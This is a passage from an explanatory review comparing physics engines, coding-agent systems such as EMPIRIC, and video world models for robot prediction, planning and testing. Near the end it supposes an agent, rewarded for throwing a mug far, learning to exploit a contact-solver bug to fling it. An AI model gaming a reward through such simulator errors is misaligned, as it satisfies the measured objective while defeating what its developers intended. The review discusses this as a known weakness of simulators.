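| The same, with the boxes in new places | 62.2% | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The networks predicted pushes like those in their training data more accurately than the engine did. When the boxes were moved, the formula did nearly twice as well as the network, even though that network was first trained to reproduce the formula's outputs. The combination of the two did best in every comparison, and moving the boxes barely reduced its performance.

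Combining the two also required less data. For the pushed block, the combination reached its final accuracy with 2,500 recorded pushes, while the network alone was still less accurate after 6,500.

A learned correction can make the engine's predictions worse, because nothing stops it from adding energy or making objects overlap. Ajay and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect a correction to work on new shapes and materials only if the engine makes similar errors on them.

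*NeuralSim* (Heiden, Millard and colleagues, 2020) puts the network inside the engine, where it adjusts a force such as friction before the engine calculates the motion. Cameras record positions, not friction forces, so training has to work backwards from errors in position. This is possible because the engine is *differentiable*, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in any internal quantity would alter the final position.

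In one test, the engine simulated a two-link swimmer as if it were in a vacuum, and the network learned the drag of water from the first 200 steps of ten recordings. Over 900 steps, the combined model predicted the motion much better than a recurrent network of similar size, whose predictions drifted towards an average position. The recordings came from another simulator, so this test is weak evidence about real water, though the same method also improved predictions of real pushes.

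Heiden and colleagues also penalised the network for using inputs it didn't need. On a double pendulum with friction in its joints, the network kept only the joint velocities, the inputs the friction depended on. A correction that uses only the relevant inputs is easy to check. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024) describes related systems in which a network estimates the engine's parameters, such as friction.

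### Why glue defeats a simple correction

A robot puts glue between two blocks, waits, and then lifts one of them 10 cm. If it waits a minute, the glue hardens and the other block rises 10 cm too. If it waits only ten seconds, the other block stays on the table. The blocks' positions x and the robot's action a are the same in both cases, so correction(x, a) must return the same number for both. If half the training examples are of each kind, the correction with the lowest squared error is 5 cm, which is wrong in both cases.

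More examples wouldn't help, because the state is missing a quantity. The model needs to record how long the blocks have touched, c, and update it while they stay in contact:

c(t+1) = c(t) + Δt

It also needs a rule that joins the blocks once c passes the curing time.

A network with a memory, like the one that corrected the block pushes, could learn something equivalent. But it would have to learn from examples that contact time matters, and how bonded blocks move together when a robot lifts, turns or drops them. An engine that can join two objects already calculates that motion.

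### EMPIRIC writes the missing mechanism

*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) replaced the correcting network with a program. A *coding agent*, a language model that can write, run and edit code, starts with an ordinary engine for rigid objects and adds whatever physics the engine lacks. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the agent.

At each time step, the engine first moves the objects. The agent's code then updates any hidden quantities, such as contact time. It can also push an object, join two objects or change a quantity such as the temperature of water.

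The code contains unknown numbers, such as the curing time. To estimate them, EMPIRIC replays the robot's recorded actions in the simulator with many candidate values and compares the results with what the robot observed. If θ is a set of values and E(θ) is the total squared error, measured relative to the expected noise, then

weight(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−E(θ) / 2λ)

The prior is how plausible the values seemed beforehand. λ is 1 if the program fits the recordings to within the expected noise, and larger if it fits badly. If two curing times were equally plausible at first and have errors of 10 and 14, the one with the smaller error gets 7.4 times the weight of the other when λ is 1, but only 1.6 times when λ is 4. The agent is therefore less certain which curing time is right when the program fits badly. If no values reproduce what happened, the agent has a reason to change the mechanism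 itself.

EMPIRIC chooses a plan by Monte Carlo simulation. It tries each candidate in 16 versions of the world, drawn according to these weights and with slightly different object positions. With only 16 versions, an estimated success rate of 75% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

The agent can also run an experiment before committing itself. Let r be the probability, in one version of the world, that a yes-or-no observation such as "the blocks are attached" comes out as yes. The expected information from the experiment is

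H(average r) − average H(r)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. If eight versions predict that the blocks will hold and eight predict that they will separate, the experiment is worth 1 bit. If all 16 agree, it is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if every version gives a fifty-fifty answer because the sensors are too noisy to tell.

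While the robot acts, EMPIRIC checks whether each step had the expected result. If two supposedly glued blocks come apart, for example, it stops by default, and the agent can then collect more data, estimate the numbers again or rewrite the code.

### Twenty-five runs in five simulated worlds

Liang and colleagues tested EMPIRIC on five kinds of task: toppling dominoes round a corner, gluing blocks into a bridge, releasing balloons so that a box floats at a set height, filling and boiling jugs of water, and steering a ball with fans. The supplied physics engine did not model glue, lift, heating or wind. For the domino task, it lacked only the right friction value.

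There were five runs of each kind. A run counted as solved only if the agent completed every training task and then a test task with a new arrangement, such as a longer bridge. All the systems compared used the same language model and basic robot skills.

| System | Runs solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Agent given the true mechanisms and their parameters | 25 |
| Agent with no simulator | 16 |
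| Agent given the scene and the engine's code | 14 |
| Agent that writes its own simulator from scratch | 16 |
| EMPIRIC without its tool for estimating parameters | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |

The agent given the scene and the engine's code did no better than the one with no simulator, so access to an engine wasn't enough. EMPIRIC's advantage seems to come from extending the engine and then rehearsing the robot's own movements in it. When building a domino chain around a corner, several of the other agents extended what had worked in a straight line and didn't model how a domino struck at an angle can twist instead of falling forward. In the fan world, EMPIRIC's agent added one directional force and left contact and gravity to the engine, so its model also covered new layouts.

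EMPIRIC took 12% to 18% more steps than the agent with the true mechanisms in three of the worlds and 74% more when boiling water, but 8% fewer in the fan world. Even an agent that knows the right physics still has to work out where things are from noisy readings.

The evidence for the separate parts of EMPIRIC is weaker. If estimating parameters made no difference, a gap as large as 25 to 20 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The corresponding figure for the gap between 25 and 21 is about 11%. The reduced versions solved every run with water and fans, sometimes in fewer steps than the full system, but only two and three of the five runs with balloons. All five balloon failures came from a balloon bursting on the ceiling. A rough guess can be enough when an agent can correct its mistakes, but the robot couldn't undo a burst, so it needed to know how wrong its guess might be.

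Every competitor was a coding agent, so these results don't compare an engine with a trained robot policy. Some of the competitors even fitted their own equations for wind and lift. The simulated worlds also ran on the same engine that EMPIRIC received, with the extra mechanisms switched on. Apart from unknown values such as friction, EMPIRIC's model of contact was therefore exactly right, but no engine models contact on a real table exactly. The position that Ajay and colleagues' engine predicted for a real block was off by 7 mm, even though the task was just to push it.

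### A fan and two dominoes

The test on a real robot used a fan and two large dominoes, a green one of solid wood and a lighter, hollow grey one. The robot had no information about their masses or the strength of the wind. It stood each domino about 25 cm from the fan and pressed the fan's button for two seconds. The green domino stayed upright. The grey one fell and came to rest about 12 cm further from the fan, inside the target area, which completed the training task.

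The agent wrote code for a wind force that stayed constant while the robot held the button and faded after the robot let go. The agent estimated the force at 0.40 newtons, the green object's mass at 0.30 kg and the grey object's mass at 0.16 kg.

A rough calculation shows how two gusts could reveal this much. A domino tips when the turning effect of the wind is greater than that of its weight. If the wind pushes at height h on a domino of mass m and thickness w, that happens when

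Fh > mgw/2

The dominoes are 15 cm tall and 2.9 cm thick. If the wind pushes halfway up, the grey one takes 0.30 newtons to topple and the green one 0.57, and the estimated force lies between the two. Any heavier green domino would also have stayed standing, so the experiment set only a lower limit on its mass, and the upper limit of 0.40 kg was an assumption.

For the test, the researchers moved the target further away and asked the agent to get the green domino into it. The model predicted that the fan couldn't push the domino that far from any starting position, so the agent stood the grey domino between the fan and the green one to knock the green one over. The model predicted that the green domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 cm, and it slid 9.9 cm into the target.

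The robot had never seen one domino hit another, but the engine's existing contact rules covered the collisions, and the agent's code added the wind. This is a good example of the reuse that Lake and colleagues wanted, though it comes from a single run on a single table.

EMPIRIC also started with a lot of help from the researchers, who supplied the shapes of the objects in the simulated worlds, a list of measured features for each object, and skills such as picking, placing and pushing. On the real robot, they also calibrated how hard to press the button. The agent could invent hidden quantities, but it couldn't learn to extract new features from images. The median run used 424 simulations and took 107 minutes, compared with 64 minutes for the agent with no simulator.

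### Who wrote the physics?

EMPIRIC is hard to place on either side of the dispute. Its model of glue is explicit, with a curing time stated in the code, but it was written by Claude Opus 5, a general language model and so a network trained end to end, rather than by an engineer. Botvinick and colleagues objected that an agent with hand-written models gets stuck whenever it meets something no engineer foresaw. That objection is much weaker if a network can write the missing part after a few experiments.

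Without EMPIRIC's tools, the same language model solved only 14 to 16 of the 25 runs, so the result doesn't show that the network could have managed without the engine. The model also didn't learn physics from experience alone, since language models learn from text and code that people wrote, including a great deal about glue, wind and boiling water. It's much less clear that an agent could write a mechanism that nobody has described.

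### Other world models written as programs

WorldCoder (2024) writes the entire model as Python code. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that it expresses the dynamics and rewards as functions and repairs them whenever they contradict what the agent has observed. GIF-MCTS, also from 2024, searches through many versions of a program for the one that best explains a set of recordings. Both systems use a language model heavily, which is expensive.

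One large program becomes hard to repair as a world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore had a language model write hundreds of small ones. One might cover what happens when the player touches a skull, and another how fast the player walks on a platform. The system combines their predictions by multiplying them:

p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^w₁ × p₂(next)^w₂ × …

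Each weight w reflects how well its program explains the recordings, and the system deletes programs whose weights are too low. A program that doesn't model a quantity gives every value of it the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

Researchers tested PoE-World on two Atari games after a demonstration lasting less than a minute. In Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult game of ladders and traps, its agent scored 100 points by collecting a key. WorldCoder scored nothing, and PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, still had no points after 20 million steps. PoE-World's agent also collected the key in a rearranged level for which it had no demonstration.

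It was much less impressive at Pong, the simple tennis game in which bouncing balls matter most. It lost by about 12 points on average, while WorldCoder lost by 17. Writing rules was a quick way to learn the game, but PPO played better after its 20 million steps of practice, winning by 17 points.

PoE-World also depended on a program that turned each image into a list of objects. That program was unreliable, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to fix it by hand for each game, so they tested only two. Perception was the main limitation, as it was for the engines that start from images.

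Code as Worlds, from August 2026, works from video. According to *BWM-Forge* (2026), it proposes a mechanism, builds a program to simulate it, and revises the program where the simulation differs from the video. It uses MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics, so like EMPIRIC it doesn't have to model contact from scratch. But EMPIRIC's agent can also act to test its ideas, while Code as Worlds is limited to what was filmed. *VisualPatchWorld* describes another system that acts, using short test actions to choose the general form of the dynamics before fitting it.

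Other systems divide the work between code and a video model. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent decides which mechanisms apply and revises them when something new happens. The resulting code updates the state at every step, and a video model draws the scene. 科技日报 reports that Fysiverse, a Chinese system released in July 2026, also calculates the outcome with an engine before a generative model draws it. Its developer, Zhang Lihua of Fudan University, expects the competing approaches to coexist for now and eventually merge.

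This arrangement makes sense because an engine easily gets right the falling distances that the video models got wrong. But the program itself can be wrong. *Coding Agent Is Good As World Simulator* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents write physics simulations from text prompts, and if an agent chooses the wrong mechanism, the simulation will be wrong however realistic it looks.

Few tests measure that choice separately. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) is an attempt to do so. Agents must write runnable code that builds single mechanisms from pictures, then machines with several stages, and finally whole worlds from a stated goal.

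### Rebuilding a real scene as a simulation

EMPIRIC's simulated tests began with a finished scene. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would first have to build one. Several companies and research groups are working on this step, often called *real-to-sim*.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system from SceniX, a robotics company that World Labs acquired in July. Engineers record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and the system rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. To check the simulation, they can run the same sequence of movements in it and on the real robot, without letting the robot adjust as it goes. In a task where two arms packed a box, the simulated objects' motion closely matched that of the real ones.

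Liang and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can reproduce every shape and hinge correctly without showing that a fan will push things over when switched on. Footage of a still room doesn't show what its appliances do, so someone has to switch them on, and the model then needs a mechanism to explain what happened. Reconstruction and experiments like EMPIRIC's therefore solve different parts of the problem, and a household robot would probably need both.

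### Engines used only for training

Once engineers have a simulation, they can let a policy practise in it and then leave the engine behind. The usual method is to change the physical settings from one attempt to the next. If φ is a set of values for friction, mass and so on, and R(π, φ) is the reward that policy π earns with those values, training looks for the policy that maximises

the average of R(π, φ) over φ drawn from p(φ)

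where p(φ) is the range of conditions that the engineers chose.

This works well for tasks that tolerate some error, such as closing a drawer, but precise tasks are harder. Suppose a robot has to push a mug so that it stops after 50 cm, on tables whose friction coefficient μ is between 0.1 and 0.4. The right starting speed is √(2μgd), where g is gravitational acceleration and d is the distance, so it varies from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. A policy that can't tell the tables apart has to use one speed for all of them. At 1.5 m/s, the mug slides 115 cm on the most slippery table and 29 cm on the roughest. A policy with memory could do better by nudging the mug first and judging the friction from how far it moves.

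Training across many simulator settings also helps only with errors that some setting can reproduce. Ajay, Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which real objects collided in ways that common contact models couldn't match with any parameter values. More training in a simulator that uses these models wouldn't prepare a policy for those collisions.

An imperfect simulation can still shorten training in the real environment. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues pretrained a PPO agent on Pong in the world model that PoE-World had generated, the agent needed 200,000 steps in the real game to do better than random play, compared with a million without pretraining.

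Some policies trained this way do work on real machines. Heiden and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 simulated steps to copy a controller that calculates the forces on a walking robot's feet. The network took 0.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 milliseconds for the controller. It made a real four-legged robot trot in place, though the robot's body was slightly lower than it should have been.

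World Labs makes the much broader claim that policies trained entirely in simulation worked on various real robots and tasks and ran reliably for hours. It also reports that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on the real robots. If these results hold up, they strongly support using physics engines as training tools. But the company was testing its own product, and "zero real-world training data" refers only to the policy. The simulation was built from recordings of the real task, so each new task still requires some real-world work.

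The gap between simulation and reality is easiest to measure in tasks involving contact. When Ajay, Bauza and colleagues trained their disc-pushing model only on simulated pushes, it succeeded at all 25 hard pushes in simulation but only 17 of 25 on the real robot. After further training on 1,200 real pushes, it succeeded at 24 of 25. Without more data, it then managed 23 of 25 on a plywood surface and 22 of 25 with the two discs swapped. The robot used the model to plan each push, so these results show how well a model, rather than a policy, transfers. They suggest that a modest amount of real data can close most of the gap for two metal discs.

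In the simulation that Zeng and colleagues used, which had no air resistance, the throwing formula put 83% of familiar objects in the right box, compared with 61% in the real world. Air resistance may not be the only reason for the gap, because the objects also differed, but a robot that had practised only in that simulation could not have learned about drag.

Soft materials are even harder to simulate. World Labs acknowledges that cables, packaging and tools bend in ways that simple models can't fully capture, and says it combines several modelling techniques to deal with this. If an engine treats a plastic bag as a rigid box, varying the box's weight and friction will never produce a fold, so the policy won't encounter one until it runs on the real robot.

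## Steering, editing and planning with each kind of model

Someone with a working model of a mug on a table might want four kinds of control over it. They might want the model to respond correctly to actions, such as a particular push, and to let them change physical parameters, such as friction. If the simulated mug fell off, they might also want to ask "what if" questions, such as whether a gentler push would have kept it on the table, and to inspect why the model predicted a fall.

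A physics engine provides all four because every quantity in it has a name. The push is one term in the total force, and friction is a number the user can edit. To answer a "what if" question, the user saves the starting state, changes one value and reruns the engine, so any difference between the runs comes from that change. To see why the mug fell, the user can print the contact forces at each step, just as anyone can read the curing time in EMPIRIC's code for glue.

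A learned simulator still lets users set some physical properties directly. The Neural Physics Engine, for example, takes mass as an input, though nobody should trust it for masses far outside its training range. A video world model has no mass input, so its users have to work through the inputs it was trained to accept, usually pictures, text or a robot's movements, and then check whether the video changed in the right way.

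### Responding to a robot's actions

An *action-conditioned* video model takes the current image and a list of planned actions, and predicts the frames that follow. It serves as the transition function F, with images in place of states.

In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models handle unfamiliar scenes. They built eight simulated tasks, recorded more than 15,000 trajectories, and trained a separate model from scratch for each task. The table gives the average squared error in thousandths, counting only the pixels that change noticeably in the true video.

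| Task | What changed in the unfamiliar test | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stacking cubes | Position of the target | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pushing a rope | Length of the rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Draping a cloth over a ball | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Pushing sand | More grains | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pouring water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
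| Moving a seven-jointed arm | Wider range of goals | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Moving a two-jointed arm | New goal positions | 5.6 | 8.9 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the models generalise well on simple geometric tasks, such as pushing cubes and moving the two-jointed arm, but worse on cloth and the seven-jointed arm. Whole-picture scores roughly match this conclusion, but most of each picture is a still background. On the moving pixels alone, the two-jointed arm's error rose by 58%, and the rope's error rose almost fivefold, though rope was the easiest task under familiar conditions. The cube error fell, perhaps because some of the new scenes contained only one cube.

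The videos also contain mistakes that an engine with a stored list of objects wouldn't make. Cubes sometimes vanish, and some of the water disappears when the amount is unfamiliar. But these models weren't pretrained on general video, so they are weak evidence about what large video generators can do.

The form in which a model receives the actions also matters. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) replaced the usual list of motor commands with pictures of the robot's skeleton in its future poses, calculated from the robot's geometry. The video model then only had to predict how everything else would respond. On unfamiliar tasks and robots, its picture-quality scores were on average 16.8% better than those of the best competing method. Part of this learned model's generality therefore comes from engineers' explicit description of how the robot's joints fit together.

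### Asking for a particular gravity

The obvious way to change a physical parameter in a video generator is to describe it in the prompt. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tried this with three open generators in *PhysWeep*. They gave each generator a first frame and a prompt describing the conditions, such as a fall on the Moon or on Jupiter. They tracked the object in the generated video and fitted the equation of motion to its path to estimate the gravity shown. The same procedure recovered the correct values almost perfectly from a simulator's videos.

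The prompt had no detectable effect in any of the three models. Each generated video starts from random noise set by a number called the *seed*, and in two of the models the seed often mattered far more than the prompt. With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of 11.4 m/s² for every requested value from 5 to 15, and with another it produced about 7.1. These average 9.3, close to Earth's 9.8, so averaging over seeds could make the model seem to default to realistic gravity when neither seed produced it. When asked for different amounts of bounce, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter showed balls bouncing almost perfectly every time. In LTX-Video, the object mostly stayed near its starting position, even when the prompt asked for "violent rapid acceleration downward".

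These results are limited. In 10 of the 18 combinations of model and parameter, no video contained motion that fitted the law, and only five combinations gave enough usable videos to estimate a response. Khanbayov and Kurban could rule out a modest response in only one of those five. They also used plain shapes and fairly old models.

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, on everyday scenes such as a book sliding into a can. Their prompts gave gravity, friction and starting speed as numbers. To measure these values in a video, they simulated its scene in a physics engine with many different values and chose the one that best matched the motion. On physically correct videos, this method was off by 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed.

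The lowest errors among the ten models were 73.5% for gravity, 68.7% for friction and 53.5% for speed. These errors were measured on roughly the tenth of results where the motion showed the value most clearly, so unclear videos can't explain them. MiniMax H3 had the lowest gravity error, but when prompted for the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², it produced a video that matched 11.8 m/s². Across the ten models, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correct videos.

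With training, the numbers in a prompt can partly control the physics in a generated video. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Wan 2.2 on simulated videos with known physical values and added an encoder that feeds each number directly to the network. On four kinds of interaction left out of the training, the speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%, depending on the style of prompt, and the gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%. Errors in gravity and ramp friction also fell on real videos.

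This is encouraging, but the four new interactions used familiar objects and ranges of values, so the test doesn't show how the network would perform with gravity outside those ranges. Physics engines also produced all of the training videos, so the network learned to respond to a gravity setting from the output of programs that already had one.

Other developers have tried giving the generator a force as an input instead of describing the force in words, as in *Force Prompting* (2025). Khanbayov and Kurban propose using their procedure to check the claims made for such methods, since it needs only the finished videos.

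### Two futures from one scene

A "what if" question compares two futures that start from the same scene. In one *PhysResponse* test, a book slides towards a can at one of two speeds, and in the simulation only the faster book tips the can onto a shelf. A model passes if it gets both outcomes right. There are 51 such pairs, each with two opposite outcomes.

Scoring pairs exposes models that don't respond to the change. A model that shows the same outcome at both speeds will get half of the individual videos right and none of the pairs. PhysRVG, a model with extra training in physics, scored exactly 50% and 0% near the tipping points. MiniMax H3 was the most accurate on individual videos near the tipping points, at 67.0% and 69.6% with two styles of prompt, but got only 23.1% and 18.7% of the pairs right. The larger version of Wan 2.2 did best on pairs, with 30.7% and 42.1%.

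Even those scores are inflated, because the prompts described the expected outcome. When the prompts left it out, no model got more than 12.0% of the pairs right. Tossing a coin for each outcome would get 25%. The models did worse because they tended to show the same outcome for both halves of a pair. An AI system judged the outcomes and agreed with people 79% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain, but that error rate couldn't make a responsive model score zero.

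A correct outcome is also weak evidence that the physics behind it is right. Among 2,385 results that Li, Zhang and colleagues scored for both gravity and outcome, 929 had the right outcome with a large error in gravity, and 48 had the wrong outcome with a small error. Training on their simulated videos lowered the gravity error but did not reliably raise scores on the pairs. One version's score rose from 0% to 15.0% with its own style of prompt, while another's fell from 8.3% to 4.8%.

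### Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can explore and alter while they run. Genie 2 turned a single picture into a playable 3D world controlled by keyboard and mouse (Google DeepMind, 2024). Genie 3 added events that users could trigger by typing, which the keynote description in NeurIPS's *Genie 3* presents as a way to model counterfactuals, or "what if" cases.

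Genie 4 followed in October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, users can change the weather, move the camera or add characters with live text, in scenes where objects collide and water flows. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, helps direct the action by splitting a complicated prompt into smaller steps, monitoring the scene as Genie generates it, and revising the steps if the user asks for something unplanned.

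This makes Genie 4 easy to steer, but it also obscures where the physics comes from. If a cat jumps onto a shelf and a vase falls off, Genie may have predicted the fall from the scene, or Gemini may have included it in the plan. The arrangement is also not a proper "what if" test, which has to hold everything else fixed. Google DeepMind says that objects and visual details in Genie 4 can drift, especially in longer sessions and after several complex edits.

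The company also says that interactions among several independent agents remain a research problem, that the model doesn't reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy, and that it supports about a minute of continuous interaction. Gangwar reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, but either duration is far too short for a robot tidying a kitchen.

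In an early robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the robot carrying them out. The company calls this an infinite playground for robotics simulations. The setup could supply varied practice scenes, but it would be a poor test of the plan. If a caption describes the robot picking up a pipette and Genie follows it, the video will show a successful grasp even if a real grasp would slip.

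### Finding out why

An engine's log of forces and contacts is complete, but it doesn't always provide a short explanation. When a full drawer of cutlery shifts, thousands of contacts contribute. The user can still narrow down the cause by removing one fork and rerunning the scene.

Video models are harder to inspect than physics engines. It is hard to control a video model through its internal activity, since Joseph and colleagues had to change dozens of axes together to set one direction of motion in V-JEPA 2. A model's text answers are not a reliable guide to its video either, because Cosmos 3 Super gave correct answers about scenes that it then animated wrongly.

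The replay method in *PhysResponse* gives a more useful diagnosis. It can show, for instance, that an object in a video falls as though gravity were 11.8 m/s². But it works only if everything else about the scene is known. A sliding object slows at a rate of μg, so its motion reveals only the product of the friction coefficient μ and gravity g. A deceleration of 1.96 m/s² fits a friction coefficient of 0.2 on the Earth or 1.21 on the Moon, and the video alone can't show which is right. The method also describes only the motion the network generated, not how the network produced it.

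### How planning magnifies errors

Planning is unusually sensitive to a model's errors, because an agent that picks the plan its model rates highest also tends to pick the one the model overrates most.

Suppose a robot compares 100 equally good plans using a model whose prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero. The plan with the highest score is the one the model overrates most. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan will be overrated by about that much on average. If the model's estimates of success have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the robot will overestimate its chosen plan's chance of success by about 25 points.

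Searching harder makes this worse. The winner is overrated by about 1.5s with 10 plans and 3.2s with 1,000.

Planning can still be worthwhile, because real plans differ in quality. If their true values also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, then for 100 plans

overrating = 2.5s² / √(s² + τ²)

true gain over an average plan = 2.5τ² / √(s² + τ²)

When τ equals s, both come to about 1.8s. The robot's plan is much better than one picked at random, but it achieves only half the predicted improvement.

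Real errors aren't independent, which can help or hurt. If the model underestimates the table's friction by the same amount in every plan, the ranking of plans may not change. But errors are usually largest for actions unlike those in the training data, and a thorough search will try many of those. If the model lets a gripper pass through a mug in some odd pose, the plan that uses that pose may look like the quickest way to the other side.

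### Planning with imagined video

In World Action Planner, a general vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, proposes a movement, and a video world model generates what would follow. Gemini then checks the generated video and corrects obvious mistakes. For example, if the gripper is going to hit the rim of a basket, Gemini raises the path. The system next generates the outcomes of several nearby positions, and Gemini chooses among them.

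Zhang, Huang and Du compared their system with π0.5 and with DreamSteer, a planner that imagines and ranks actions proposed by a policy. They also compared it with a version that had the same Gemini model and skills but no imagined video.

| Success rate | Two tasks in a row | New layouts | New tasks | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| DreamSteer | 20.0% | 10.7% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
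| Same system without imagined video | 42.0% | 37.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| World Action Planner | 72.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of prediction, which is large. On the real robot, the full system succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, and the version without imagination succeeded in 4. Before those attempts, the world model had trained on only ten recordings from that setup, all failures. DreamSteer also had a world model but could choose only among actions the policy proposed.

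The way a planner searches can matter more than the accuracy of its model. Zhang, Huang and Du gave another planner, VLMPC, the exact simulator in place of imagined video. With 16 samples per decision, its success rates on the three kinds of simulated task were 46%, 50% and 76%. With six samples and an imperfect model, World Action Planner did better on the first two and about as well on the third, because Gemini's corrections directed the search. Using few samples also limits the overrating to about 1.3s for six independent plans.

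Their error analysis leads to a similar conclusion. The loss from searching too coarsely shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of dimensions searched. Halving that loss in three dimensions takes eight times as many candidates. The errors of the world model and the judge are separate terms in the same bound, and extra candidates don't reduce them.

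The paper also proves a version of the argument that knowledge of dynamics can be reused. The planner's guaranteed error doesn't grow with the number of tasks, whereas an imitator's error can. But the guarantee favours planning only above roughly H⁴SA/ε tasks, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable error. With 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 million tasks. For a robot with a few dozen jobs, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

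### Models that have seen too few failures

Planning requires accurate predictions of the results of bad actions as well as good ones, but most robot recordings show people doing a task correctly. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects world models. They took successful simulated grasps, shifted the gripper's position, angle or timing, and recorded what happened to the object. They then had five pretrained models predict the result and compared each with a baseline that repeats the first frame.

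| Average error in the object's position | Before extra training | After training that included failures |
|---|---|---|
| First frame repeated | 9.38 | |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.62 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | 8.40 | |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.51 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 8.63 | |

Two of the five models did worse than the frozen picture, and the best was only 10.4% better. The models tended to predict that objects would stay near where they started, even when the gripper had pushed or turned them. A planner using such a model could wrongly rate a clumsy reach past a wine glass as harmless. The same error could make a robot policy score too high in a test.

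Extra training on about 25,600 simulated clips, nearly half of them from failed attempts, helped two of the three models that received it. Cosmos 3 Nano's error fell by 28% overall and by 35% on objects that weren't in the extra training. Its error in predicting how the results of two actions would differ, which matters most for planning, fell by 43%. Most of the improvement in object position came from the data. Two additional training objectives, which focus on the area of contact and on tracking points on an object's surface, lowered that error only from 6.81 to 6.51.

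Adding failed examples isn't a reliable fix for every model, since DreamDojo became better at predicting the gripper but worse at predicting object motion. Successful examples remained useful because they were the best way to teach a model that a firmly grasped object stays in the gripper.

### Testing robots in a learned simulator

Developers can also use a world model to test a policy before it runs on a real machine. The policy receives an image, chooses actions, and receives the frames that the world model predicts for those actions. Repeating this gives a complete trial without risk to people or equipment.

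*BWM* (2026) describes an open model built for this purpose. On six tasks with a real robot arm, the model's predicted success rates for one policy correlated with the real ones at 0.908. Its training data for this test included failures. The model's generated videos were also used to train policies, which succeeded 71% of the time on the real robot, compared with 53% for those trained with the best competing simulator.

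The correlation of 0.908 is high, but with only six tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.99. A high correlation also shows only that tasks with lower success rates on the real robot tended to have lower rates in the simulator. A simulator that added 20 points to every success rate would still have a correlation of exactly 1. The hardware test used a single policy, so it doesn't show that the simulator can be used to distinguish a safer policy from a more dangerous one. *BWM* also compares policies, but it checks those comparisons against a physics simulator instead of a real robot.

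Rare accidents matter most in safety testing, but a model trained mostly on successes predicts them worst. A record without accidents in a learned simulator is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe, unless the developers have shown that the simulator predicts accidents in the situations where real robots have them.

### Where engines lose their advantage

Planners can exploit a written engine's errors as well. An engine that stops correcting contacts after a fixed number of passes can leave two objects slightly overlapping and then force them apart too hard. Over millions of attempts, an agent rewarded for throwing a mug as far as possible could learn to jam it into a corner so that this error flings it across the room. Once engineers notice the error, they can usually find the faulty rule and repair it, which they can't do with a network.

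A named parameter can still have the wrong value. If the file gives a table's friction as 0.2 and the real value is 0.3, a mug that starts at 2 m/s will stop after 68 cm instead of the predicted 102 cm. Even with the right values, an engine may be inaccurate. *GAUGE* (2026) ran engines with calibrated physical parameters, compared the results with repeated recordings of real objects in 22 families of tasks, and found that accuracy depended strongly on the kind of object, from rigid bodies to cables, textiles and soft solids. The video models in the same study often produced paths that looked natural, or even fitted an equation well, but had the wrong acceleration or period of oscillation.

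The best argument for steering a learned model is that it can start from scenes nobody has modelled. An engine needs shapes, materials and contact settings for everything in the scene, and *BWM* cites the effort of building and calibrating these as a main reason to learn a simulator instead. One of Google DeepMind's examples for Genie 4 is a river of pink satin that winds through a meadow and lifts in the wind. An engine with a good cloth model could calculate that motion and let the user set the satin's weight, but someone would first have to model the meadow, the fabric and the wind. Genie 4 needs only a description to make the satin billow convincingly, although the user does not set its weight.
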